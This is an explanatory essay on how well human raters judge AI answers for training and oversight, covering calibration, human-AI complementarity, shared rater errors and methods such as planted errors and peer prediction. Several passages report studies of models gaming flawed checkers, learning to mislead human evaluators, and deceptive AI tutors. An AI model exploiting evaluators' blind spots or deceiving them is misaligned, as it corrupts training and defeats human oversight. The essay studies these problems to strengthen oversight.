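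Even when raters are right to abstain, the developer loses training data. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), pairs of answers that are hard to choose between have a disproportionate influence on what a reward model learns, so if raters skip those pairs, the developer loses some of the most useful labels. Missing labels are better than wrong ones, but a developer who wants a model to learn about doses still needs someone who can judge them.

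### Weighting votes and labels

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether giving more weight to confident judgements would improve training. The extra weight could go to the more confident raters, or to the verdicts that a given rater is more confident about.

When several people vote on an answer, the best weight for each independent vote is:

Weight = ln(c / (1 − c))

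Here c is the probability that the vote is right and ln is the natural logarithm. A vote with a 90% chance of being right has a weight of 2.20, and one with a 70% chance has a weight of 0.85. Suppose A marks a dose as accurate with 90% confidence, while two colleagues mark it as inaccurate with 70% confidence each. A wins by 2.20 to 1.69. But when A reports 90% confidence, A is right only 66% of the time, so A's vote should have a weight of 0.66. If the colleagues are well calibrated, they should have won, with a 74% chance of being right.

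Weighting votes by confidence requires raters to be calibrated, or at least to mean the same thing by "90%". Otherwise the most overconfident rater has the most influence.

Weighting a single rater's labels by confidence helps only if the rater has resolution, meaning they tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose a developer weights each label in proportion to how far the rater's confidence exceeds 50%, so that a label given at 90% counts twice as much as one given at 70%. The weighted accuracy of B's labels rises from 65% to 73%, while A's stays at 65%. The AISI agenda presents such weighting as an open question, and the answer probably depends on how many raters resemble B.

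The company should also ask raters for their confidence at the same time as their verdict. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, that page presented the rejected response as their choice. People failed to notice the swap in 91% of those cases, and some praised details of the response they had rejected. This may be partly because many choices were nearly toss-ups. Also, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness at some point. Still, if people can defend a choice they didn't make, we may not learn much about the original verdict from a confidence rating given on a later page.

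### Choosing between a person and an AI system

A person can be well calibrated and still be the wrong one to ask. If a biochemist is right about doses 76% of the time and knows it, the company should still use an AI system that is right 90% of the time. Combining the two helps only when people get the items on which they do better:

Gain over AI alone = (share of items given to people) × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on them)

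This requires calibration, so that the two confidence ratings share a scale and can be compared, and resolution, so that they vary between items in a way that reveals the exceptions.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 lay raters from Prolific answered the items and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, with at least three people per item. The AI system, GPT-5-mini, answered each item 20 times and also gave its confidence.

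The researchers left out one source on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining items to rescale both sets of confidence ratings and choose rules for combining them, then tested the rules on the other 952 items. On those 952, the majority answer among the human raters was right 49.9% of the time and the AI was right 68.9% of the time. The best combinations were right 69.3% of the time, which is four more items than the AI alone.

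| | Items | Share | AI's average confidence, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% | 81% |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 27.9% | 77% |
| Only people right | 85 | 8.9% | 65% |
| Both wrong | 211 | 22.2% | 52% |

Giving items to people could improve accuracy only on the 85 that people got right and the AI got wrong. Perfect choices would have brought accuracy to 77.8%, but the system gave people just nine of the 85. Since the net gain was four items, it must also have given people about five that the AI would have got right and people got wrong. The AI was fairly confident on most of the 85, and much less confident on the items that both got wrong. A rule that sends people the items the AI is least confident about will therefore mostly send them items they can't answer either.

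The raters' own confidence hardly helped. Rules that used only the AI's confidence reached 69.2%, and rules that also used the raters' confidence reached 69.3%, a difference of one item. Even when Xu and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best threshold, they reached only 69.5%, and adding the raters' confidence did not improve on that.

In an appendix, the researchers checked how well raters' confidence matched their accuracy. For each item, they averaged the confidence of the raters who gave the majority answer. Rescaling these averages cut the calibration error from 16 percentage points to 4 and the Brier score from 0.253 to 0.222, without changing any answers. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, so the original ratings were slightly worse than no information, and the rescaled ones were somewhat better.

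Much of that improvement may come from knowing which tasks were hard. The human majority was right on 83% of the conversations with a deceptive tutor but on only 13% of the items from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. A forecaster who always gave the raters' average accuracy for an item's source would have scored about 0.206, better than the raters' rescaled confidence. The AI's rescaled confidence scored 0.174, barely better than the 0.179 that a similar forecaster would get for the AI's answers. A company could therefore get much of the information in these confidence ratings by recording accuracy for each type of task.

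On the three sets of conversations about deception, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People had most to offer on these sets, which made up 19% of the test items but contained a third of the 85 that only people got right. In one set, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud that the AI missed, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. As with A, rescaling the confidence ratings can't help here, because they contain no information about which answers are right.

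The experiment can't show whether combining people and AI helps in general. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one they observed, which is about the 5% rate at which a standard test would find an effect if none existed. The raters could also use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have led them to make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini. They weren't specialists, and a biochemist rating pharmacology answers might add more than they did, or be more reluctant to defer to the AI.

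Jain and colleagues had better results with fact-checking. Their AI system researched 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and rated each one 50 times. They used the share of ratings that agreed as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the majority of human raters on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The formula gives the same gain of 1.6 points, since people were 10.8 points more accurate on 14.6% of the sentences.

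The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it is. But a range of other thresholds also produced a significant gain, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice. The raters' confidence played no part in the gain. The company needed to know when the AI was likely to be wrong and how well raters did on those items, but the raters didn't need to know either.

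The two experiments probably had different results because the human raters of facts were nearly as good as the AI, and because the AI's confidence was a much better guide to its mistakes. A company can't assume that either will be true of its own raters and AI. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier and found that they were 88% confident on average but only 79% right. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. When asked to predict someone's death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34%, but it was under 10%.

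A model that is overconfident on hard items will keep items that it should hand to people. The results on the lifespan questions are somewhat encouraging, though. Models designed to reason at length averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% score, while ordinary chat models were overconfident by about 14 points. Newer models may do better still, but a company would need to check this on its own tasks.

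### Reporting assurance to others

A hospital that buys a medical chatbot may want to know how many of its approved answers are wrong. For this, a rater's confidence needs to be right only on average. If the hospital took rater A's average confidence of 80% at face value, it would expect 20 wrong verdicts in 100, when there are 35. A rater who was right 65% of the time and said "65%" about every verdict would give the hospital the correct total, even though these ratings would have no resolution, meaning they wouldn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. The hospital needs resolution only if it also wants to know which answers to double-check.

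The average also has to come from similar work. A biochemist with an excellent record on enzymes can sincerely report 95% confidence in a batch that is mostly about doses, and the hospital can't tell that the record doesn't apply.

Combining several people's assurances is riskier, because they may all miss the same mistakes. Suppose three biochemists each miss 10% of the serious mistakes in a set of answers. If they miss them independently, about one mistake in a thousand will get past all three. But suppose 5% of the mistakes involve something none of them ever learned, such as a weekly dosing schedule. Each still misses 10% overall, but about one mistake in twenty now gets past all three. Multiplying their individual error rates would understate the risk of a shared miss about fiftyfold, even though each rate is correct.

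In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people using AI agents for safety research could combine correct pieces of research into an overconfident assessment of whether a system is safe. Mistakes by AI agents that share training data and parameters may be more correlated than mistakes by human researchers, so ten studies that agree may provide much less evidence than they seem to. They also expect the mistakes that remain after training to be mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. These arguments about future systems are not experimental results, but existing experiments on training support the concern about mistakes that reviewers miss.

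### Why shared mistakes damage training

Averaging thousands of labels largely cancels out raters' mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated, but not if the raters all make the same one. If they all wrongly approve daily methotrexate, for example, more labels will only reinforce the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions, a hypothesis they haven't yet tested. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* likewise argues that sampling enough human answers can overcome random noise, but that a method must also withstand people who are systematically wrong.

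Some simple algebra shows what random mistakes do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which a program or another model checks each answer and rewards the ones it accepts. If the checker's mistakes are random, the useful part of the reward shrinks to:

Signal kept = 1 − (share of wrong answers approved) − (share of right answers rejected)

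While this number is positive, the model still improves, but more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

Suppose a group of biochemists approves 20% of false claims about enzymes and rejects 5% of true ones. The signal kept is a good 0.75. With methotrexate doses, they approve 95% of answers that wrongly say "once a day" and reject 20% of those that correctly say "once a week", because a weekly tablet seems odd to them. The signal for doses is −0.15, so training pushes the model towards the dangerous schedule. If three quarters of the claims concern enzymes and both types contain the same share of false claims, the overall signal is 0.53, which is high enough to hide the problem with doses.

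Models can withstand a lot of random error. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after training without errors. (Another model broke down when they reversed 30%, so this tolerance isn't guaranteed.)

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic mistakes by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker and using it to train small models to add and subtract decimals. Random mistakes delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Rejecting right answers written in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format. But approving wrong answers that had a recognisable feature could do lasting damage.

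Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker approved anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write something resembling computer code and then give an arbitrary number. By the end of training, 0.6% of its answers were right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict this, because few of the early answers contained the word and the model only later learned to produce more of the answers that the checker wrongly approved.

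When the checker approved answers that were close to correct, it soon approved nearly every wrong answer. This kind of training compares several answers to the same question, so once all of them earn the reward, the model has nothing to learn from. The methotrexate answer is this kind of near miss, since only one word of the dosing schedule is wrong. But human raters are less consistent than a program, so their blind spots might be harder for a model to exploit.

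Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had already found a related effect with human evaluators and the small models of the time. Training the models on imitations of human approval made people approve their answers more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. People approved more of the wrong answers, and when judging answers about long texts, they also gave full confidence to more of the wrong ones. Their pay discouraged them from admitting they were unsure, so their confidence ratings can't be read as probabilities. They were more cautious with computer programs, perhaps because they knew programs often contain hidden mistakes.

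Training an AI on raters' judgments could reduce the share of its mistakes that they notice, even if the raters themselves don't change. Suppose 100 pharmacology answers contain ten mistakes about enzymes and ten about doses, and a biochemist notices 80% of the enzyme mistakes and 5% of the dose mistakes, or 8.5 of the 20. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often the biochemist catches it, two enzyme mistakes and 9.5 dose mistakes remain. The answers are better, but the biochemist would notice only about two of the remaining 11.5 mistakes, so the share they catch falls from 43% to 18%. Because they find fewer mistakes, they may also feel surer of their verdicts. A table that corrects their confidence using answers from before the training would therefore be out of date.

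Raters' confidence could help developers limit this damage. If the biochemists report 55% confidence in their verdicts on doses, the developer can leave those labels out or pay a pharmacologist to replace them. If they report 95% and are wrong, filtering by confidence keeps the labels, and weighting by confidence gives them more influence. Mistakes that raters share and feel sure of are therefore the worst case, because random mistakes partly cancel out when labels are averaged, and the developer can find the ones raters feel unsure about.

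In experiments with reward models, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs where the model scored one answer only slightly higher than the other. This nearly destroyed what the model had learned, while reversing the same number of labels on clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. Raters are probably least sure about close pairs, so mistakes made with low confidence can also do great harm. But Wu reversed every label in the group, which is far more systematic than guessing. If raters were guessing and said so, the developer could drop those labels.

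Developers may miss the damage if they rely on the usual measure, how often the reward model prefers the right answer. When Wu reversed 10% of all labels at random, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to prompt an investigation.

### Whether individual self-knowledge matters

A company could reasonably object that it doesn't need any single rater to know how well they judge. It can ask several people, take the majority answer and send disputed items to a specialist. It can also let an AI system choose which items people see, as Jain and colleagues did.

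Majority votes, which don't use raters' confidence, raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% for Jain and colleagues' raters and from 43.5% to 49.9% for Xu and colleagues' raters. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues had more than five ratings per sentence on average, but their raters got roughly a third of that improvement, presumably because some sentences misled most of them.

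Adding more judges can't overcome this. If n judges' mistakes have an average correlation of r, their votes are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI models, acting as judges, were together worth about two independent votes. A correlation of 0.44 between judges would produce this result, and at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent votes. A group of people with varied backgrounds may do better than the AI models, but a group of biochemists who all took similar courses may not.

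Using raters with different training could protect a company even if no rater got better at judging what they know. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the model did not learn to exploit a planted mistake that occurred only half the time, because the reward for it was too unreliable. Similarly, if half the raters of a dose were nurses who knew the weekly schedule, a model might gain too little from the daily schedule to learn to recommend it. Because the nurses would disagree with the biochemists, the answer would also go to a specialist, however sure each side felt.

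AI assistance is a less dependable substitute. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two likeliest answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. Nearly all the reliable improvement came on items the AI had got right. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right, but also 61% when it was wrong. A different form of help worked better for Jain and colleagues, raising the accuracy of their combined system to 91.3%.

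In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the AI divided each question into about nine parts and gave people the parts on which it was less than 80% confident. This helped with some questions that required looking up several facts, but the majority answers were wrong on all 17 test conversations about deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. The AI divided the conversation into questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Knowing how well they judge could not have helped the human raters, because they never saw that question.

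The objection is strongest when the company has trusted answers to test its system against. Jain and colleagues could safely give people the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about because they had the correct ratings, which showed that people did better than the AI on those sentences. Without such answers, the company can't tell whether a majority is right or shares a mistake, and it has no record of raters' accuracy to correct their confidence against. If five biochemists approve the daily dose and the AI is also sure of it, no disagreement will prompt a check. The answer will reach a specialist only if one of the five realises that they don't know how often people take methotrexate, or if the company checks some unanimous verdicts at random.

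## Ways to find out, and improve, how well raters judge

If five biochemists all approve a daily dose of methotrexate, they may agree because they know the drug or because none of them knows it. A company can find out which by having them rate answers that a specialist has already marked.

### Tests with known answers and planted errors

To build such a test, a specialist checks every claim in a batch of AI answers against an outside source, such as the drug's label. The company mixes these answers into the biochemists' ordinary work without identifying them, then counts how many verdicts are correct for each kind of claim. If the batch contains too few mistakes, the specialist can plant some, for example by changing "once a week" to "once a day".

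A simpler method is to ask people whether they are experts. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared self-declared experts with people who did well on a knowledge test. The 309 participants predicted the outcomes of 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections. Of these participants, 32 called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, and 116 got full marks on a 14-question test. The majority vote of the self-declared experts was right on 77.3% of races, compared with 79.6% for those with full marks and 79.1% for all participants.

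This is weaker evidence against self-declaration than it looks. Individually, the self-declared experts were slightly more accurate than the people with full marks on the quiz (68.2% against 67.0%). Each person predicted only 25 races, so each race got about seven votes from self-declared experts and about 26 from people with full marks. This difference could explain why the self-declared experts' majority did worse. The quiz also tested knowledge of politics rather than skill at predicting elections. A company should test raters on the task they will do, which here is judging AI answers about drugs.

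Planting errors in a piece of work can show how many even well-qualified people miss. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major errors of method into each paper. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine.

Some reviewers were also trained, either face to face or with a self-study package, but this had only a small effect. On the third paper, reviewers found an average of 3.0 major errors. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a scientific publishing non-profit, of an earlier report on the trial, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones soon after the training but not six months later. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so part of the training's effect may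 have been to make them harsher. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real ones a rater has missed:

Real errors in the batch = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Suppose a batch contains 20 real mistakes about enzymes and 20 about doses, and a biochemist notices 80% of the enzyme mistakes and 5% of the dose mistakes, for a total of 17. If all the planted errors concern enzymes, the biochemist will find 80% of them too, and the formula will give about 21 real errors (17 ÷ 0.8) when there are 40.

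Planted errors may well be easier to notice than natural ones, because a specialist plants the kinds of mistake that come to mind, and a changed word can clash with the text around it. Mistakes that specialists have found in answers raters had already approved make a better test. They will be harder to spot than average and so make raters look somewhat worse than they are, but underestimating raters is safer than overestimating them. The share of faulty answers also matters. In visual-search experiments with feedback, people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, so a test in which half the answers are faulty may overstate the proportion of errors a rater would catch in ordinary work where one answer in twenty is faulty.

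Goldfarb and colleagues describe a different use of marked cases. Forum AI gives candidates for its expert panels some cases with agreed scores and some ambiguous ones, and assesses how carefully they reason rather than whether their answers match the company's. This suits questions with no agreed answer. But a biochemist can reason carefully from a wrong rule about doses, so where right answers exist, the company should also count how many each candidate gets right.

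### Confidence after an attempt

Glenberg and Epstein's students could hardly predict which questions they would get right, but they could judge their answers fairly well after giving them. A company should therefore ask raters for their verdict first and their confidence immediately afterwards, on the same page, using a scale from 50% to 100%.

Clicking "accurate" may not be much of an attempt, though. The form could instead ask the biochemist to complete "7.5 mg once a ___" before showing what the AI wrote. Someone who can't fill the gap learns that they don't know the schedule. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on an AI system's advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. The method won't help a biochemist who confidently types "day", because the AI's mistake will then seem to confirm their answer.

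Asking raters how confident they are may also make their judgments less accurate. *Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* describes an experiment in which people made more mistakes in a visual task when they had to report their confidence. A company can check for this by asking about confidence on a random half of the marked items and comparing accuracy between the halves.

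### Feedback and calibration training

Experts who soon learn whether they were right, such as weather forecasters and bridge players, can be well calibrated. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked bridge players how likely the final contract in each hand was to be made. The experts' probabilities closely matched the results, while the amateurs were overconfident.

People who know about overconfidence only from research do less well. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight people who had worked on probability judgement, including themselves. Each question had two possible answers; one example is asking which of two cities had more people. They gave the same questions to 12 untrained people and to 15 who had completed three or eleven training sessions, with feedback on their calibration after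 each one.

| | Right | Average confidence | Right when 100% sure | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 74% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | 65% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Researchers | 75% | 68% | 97% | 0.60 |

All eight researchers were underconfident. They knew that people are usually too sure of themselves and had apparently overcorrected. A company that only warns biochemists about overconfidence could make them underconfident too, and end up paying specialists to check many correct verdicts.

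The trained group was the best calibrated overall, three months to a year after training. But the last column gives a reason to doubt that they would stay calibrated in another field. It comes from this formula:

Sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard ones) ÷ (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard ones)

The ideal is 1, where confidence changes as much as accuracy does. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff defined difficulty by how close together the two numbers being compared were, not by people's mistakes. The trained people were no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained. They got 67% right here, after getting about 67% right in their last round of training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that this match in difficulty may have been luck.

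If that is right, training teaches people a suitable average confidence for one level of difficulty. Suppose someone who gets 67% right and is 65% confident on average moves to a field where they get only 50% right. At a sensitivity of 0.30, their confidence falls by about 5 points, to 60%, which leaves them 10 points overconfident.

Later experiments with simple visual tasks also found that feedback changes average confidence more easily than resolution. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 people, about half of whom were told after every trial whether they had been right. Feedback improved their calibration but did not make them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even after seven days.

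Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) had a more hopeful result in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. Over eight sessions, 29 people judged which of two images was brighter, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and earned points for how well the ratings matched their accuracy. Another 32 earned points for their performance on the task instead. The first group's confidence ratings improved more, and the improvement carried over to a memory task they had not trained on. Their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) also rose.

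The scoring rule could also explain some of this. It treated a rating of 1 as a 0% chance of being right, 2 as 33%, 3 as 67% and 4 as 100%, although the labels ran only from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The researchers kept accuracy at about 75%, so a person would score 0.81 by always answering 3 but 0.64 by always answering 2. People could therefore earn more points by learning to avoid low ratings, including on the memory task. Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, repeated the experiment with instructions that matched the scoring rule and with rewards in every session. They found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

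Even where feedback works, the benefit may not last. In *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback*, people who got feedback had more accurate confidence than others in four of the six practice sessions, but not in the final test, when the feedback had stopped. Selective feedback can also mislead. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, people rated their overall performance higher after mostly positive feedback and lower after mostly negative feedback, although they had performed equally well. Telling raters only about their mistakes may therefore make them feel less competent without improving their judgment.

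Raters should get feedback on the kind of claim they will later judge, based on a fair sample of their verdicts. A biochemist who is well calibrated about enzymes still needs feedback on separate questions about doses.

### Dividing the work

Another approach is to ask raters only about what they can check. Bowkis and colleagues describe oversight methods that split a hard task into easier parts, have people judge the parts, and combine the judgements into a verdict on the whole. For the methotrexate answer, a biochemist would check the three sentences about enzymes and folates, and a pharmacologist would check the dose. Somebody who knows pharmacology should decide how to divide the answer, because a biochemist may not notice which claims fall outside their own field.

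Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a version in which nobody needs to know the right answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. For a question with K possible answers, the method assigns one answer to each of K specialists, picks one specialist at random, and asks whether their answer is correct. Usually they say no, which rules out one option. When the AI is wrong, it has a 1 in (K − 1) chance of having picked that option, so:

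AI's accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions on which the AI chose the ruled-out option)

If there are four options and the AI chose the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 70%. Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so at this accuracy the method needs almost four times as many judgements for an equally precise estimate.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula with labels they generated from answer keys, so their simulated specialists never made mistakes, but real specialists would. If 5% of the options they ruled out were correct, the estimate in this example would fall from 70% to 61%, assuming the AI did equally well on those questions. The specialists therefore need to know the limits of their own fields very well. The method also can't show whether a particular answer is safe to use, because it estimates an AI system's accuracy over many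 questions.

There is evidence from studying people that less experienced judges can do a narrow task well. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested a tool that takes reviewers through a checklist of what a randomised trial report should contain. Trained early-career researchers who used it spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual process did. A reader can check whether a paper explains how patients were allocated to treatments without being able to judge whether the trial was a good one.

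Dividing the work fails when the problem lies in how the parts fit together. Each sentence of a treatment plan can be true while the plan is wrong for a patient with kidney disease. In *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, students who practised peer review for a semester got better at finding surface errors in writing but no better at finding problems with the text as a whole. At least one person should therefore read the complete answer and be free to raise problems that no part covered.

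Some parts of the work can be checked without a human rater. When a computer has checked a proof, mathematicians only need to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. In pharmacology, a program could compare each dose with a table of approved schedules. It would flag daily methotrexate for arthritis every time, if the table was right and the program correctly identified the drug and the disease.

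### Evidence without the AI's verdict

Raters can sometimes judge a claim outside their knowledge if they see the right evidence. Jain and colleagues tested how best to show it. They used the 280 sentences from Gemini's answers on which their fact-checking AI was least confident, and compared unassisted raters with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's work. One group saw the AI's search results and the quotations it selected. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence, and one saw two opposing arguments.

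Unassisted raters got 69.3% right. Only the search results with quotations significantly improved on this, to 73.3%. The quotations seem to have helped because they raised accuracy when the AI's own verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% for unassisted raters) without lowering it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict got 86% right when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

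One of the nine displays could easily have come out ahead by luck. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be almost one in five. The pattern of over-reliance is more convincing because it appeared in several of the groups that saw a verdict along with reasoning or confidence.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quotations also no longer helped with the difficult sentences. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute this rise to practice, although weaker raters may also have been less likely to return.

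A biochemist judging the AI's answer would probably benefit from seeing the dosing section of the drug's label beside it, with no verdict attached. Sources on enzymes and folates alone would not help with the dose. The experiment measured raters' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether evidence also helps them tell when they are wrong.

### Peer prediction

All of these methods are harder to use when no specialist can supply trusted answers. Peer prediction is meant for such cases, and infers who knows more from how well people's answers predict one another.

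*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to AI models. In a talk on the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce it with a puzzle. How many times does a coin with a radius of 1 turn as it rolls once around the edge of a disc with a radius of 3? The answer is four, because travelling around the disc adds one turn to the three expected from the ratio of the radii. Most people say three. Someone who knows the answer can usually guess that others will say three, while those who say three are unlikely to predict that anybody will say four. A person who can't solve the puzzle could therefore tell which of two people is the better mathematician by asking each what the other will answer.

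The "surprisingly popular" method uses the same asymmetry to combine votes. Rutchick and colleagues give the example of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30% of people correctly say west and expect 15% of others to agree, while the other 70% say east and expect 10% to say west. On average, people expect 11.5% to say west, but 30% do. Because "west" is more popular than expected, the method picks it over the majority's answer.

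The method's record on real predictions is modest. When students predicted American football games, it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a simple majority. Among students who had done well on a football quiz, it was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the majority. When a knowledgeable group predicted basketball games, the figures were 67.3% and 65.9%. The method seems to need a good number of people who know the subject, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

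Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use people's predictions of one another to weight their probabilities:

Weight = the gap between a person's own probability and the average they expect from others

Suppose four biochemists each give the daily dose an 80% chance of being right and expect others to average 75%, while a pharmacologist gives it 5% and expects others to average 70%. The simple average of their estimates is 65%. If each person's weight is the gap between their own estimate and the average they expect from others, the pharmacologist's weight is 65 and each biochemist's is 5. The weighted average is then about 23%, so the group rejects the dose.

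The researchers tried this with 459 people and 500 true-or-false science statements. After they pushed both averages towards 0 or 100% in the same way, the weighted average beat a simple average by about six points on a transformed Brier score from 0 to 100. This is a useful gain for a method that needs no record of anyone's past accuracy. But a biochemist who holds an eccentric theory and knows that nobody else believes it would get as much weight as the pharmacologist. And although the method can find knowledge that only a minority holds, the weighted average stays at 80% if the group has no pharmacologist.

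Qiu and colleagues use a separate model, which they call the expert, to score each answer by how much it helps to predict another participant's answer:

Score = log(probability of the other answer, given this one) − log(probability of the other answer)

They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again with these scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the model doing the scoring was about 60 times smaller. They also prove that answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone starts with the same beliefs, and approximately the best if the group is large and diverse. The proof does not cover participants who collude.

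The experiments involved no human raters. Shared training would be a problem with people, because biochemists who had learned the same wrong rule would give verdicts that predict one another well. A company that tried peer prediction would do best to recruit raters from several fields and include some items that are already marked, in case the raters all make the same mistakes.

### An experiment with neighbouring-field raters

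An experiment missing from the literature would make it easier to choose between these methods. It could compare how 60 biochemists, 60 clinical pharmacologists and 60 lay raters judge the same AI work.

The study could use 400 claims from a current AI system's pharmacology answers. Half would be about how drugs work and half about clinical use, with about a quarter of each kind false. As far as possible, the false claims should be mistakes the system actually made. Two pharmacologists who are not among the raters would mark every claim independently, using drug labels and guidelines, before anyone else saw it. The researchers would keep the claims the pharmacologists disagreed on and analyse them separately.

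Each rater would judge 200 claims, shown within the full answers. For each claim, they would give a verdict and a probability from 50% to 100% that the verdict was right. They would then say whether they would pay a small fee to have a specialist check it. They would not look anything up or learn any results until the end. At a minute per claim, this would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The researchers would randomly split each person's claims into two sets of 100, with the same mix of claims in each. They would use one set to sort raters into stronger and weaker halves and to correct their average confidence. They would take all the results from the other set, so that luck in the sorting did not affect the results.

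Before they start, the researchers should write down which results would support relying on the biochemists. The biochemists' confidence should fall about as much as their accuracy when they move from claims about mechanisms to claims about clinical use. If accuracy fell from 88% to 62% and average confidence from 87% to 66%, their sensitivity would be 0.81. If average confidence fell only to 84%, their sensitivity would be 0.12, and they would be overconfident by 22 points on the claims about clinical use, which they know least about.

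The biochemists' confidence must also separate right verdicts from wrong ones among the clinical claims. If it only fell for clinical claims in general, a company could get the same benefit by sending all of them to a pharmacologist without asking the biochemists how sure they were. Suppose a specialist checks the least confident half of each biochemist's clinical verdicts. Checking a random half would find 50% of the mistakes on average. If the least confident half contained 75% of them, the biochemists' doubts would help the specialist choose what to check. If it contained 52%, or no more than the lay raters' least confident half did, the biochemists' training would have given them no useful sense of their own mistakes, even if they made fewer than the lay raters.

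The researchers should also count the false claims that most biochemists approved with high confidence. Even a few dangerous ones, such as daily dosing of methotrexate, would be a strong reason not to let biochemists give final approval, however well they did on average, because asking more biochemists would not expose the mistake. They might still be useful for rejecting answers with faulty biochemistry. If the pharmacologists did equally badly, the problem would be how people judge AI answers in general, and hiring specialists would not solve it.

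Having only about 50 false clinical claims would limit the precision of these estimates. The share of biochemists who approved a false claim would range from almost none to nearly all, depending on the claim. If that share had a standard deviation of 30 points across claims, its average would have a margin of error of about eight points, however many biochemists took part. Money for a larger study would be better spent on more claims than on more raters.

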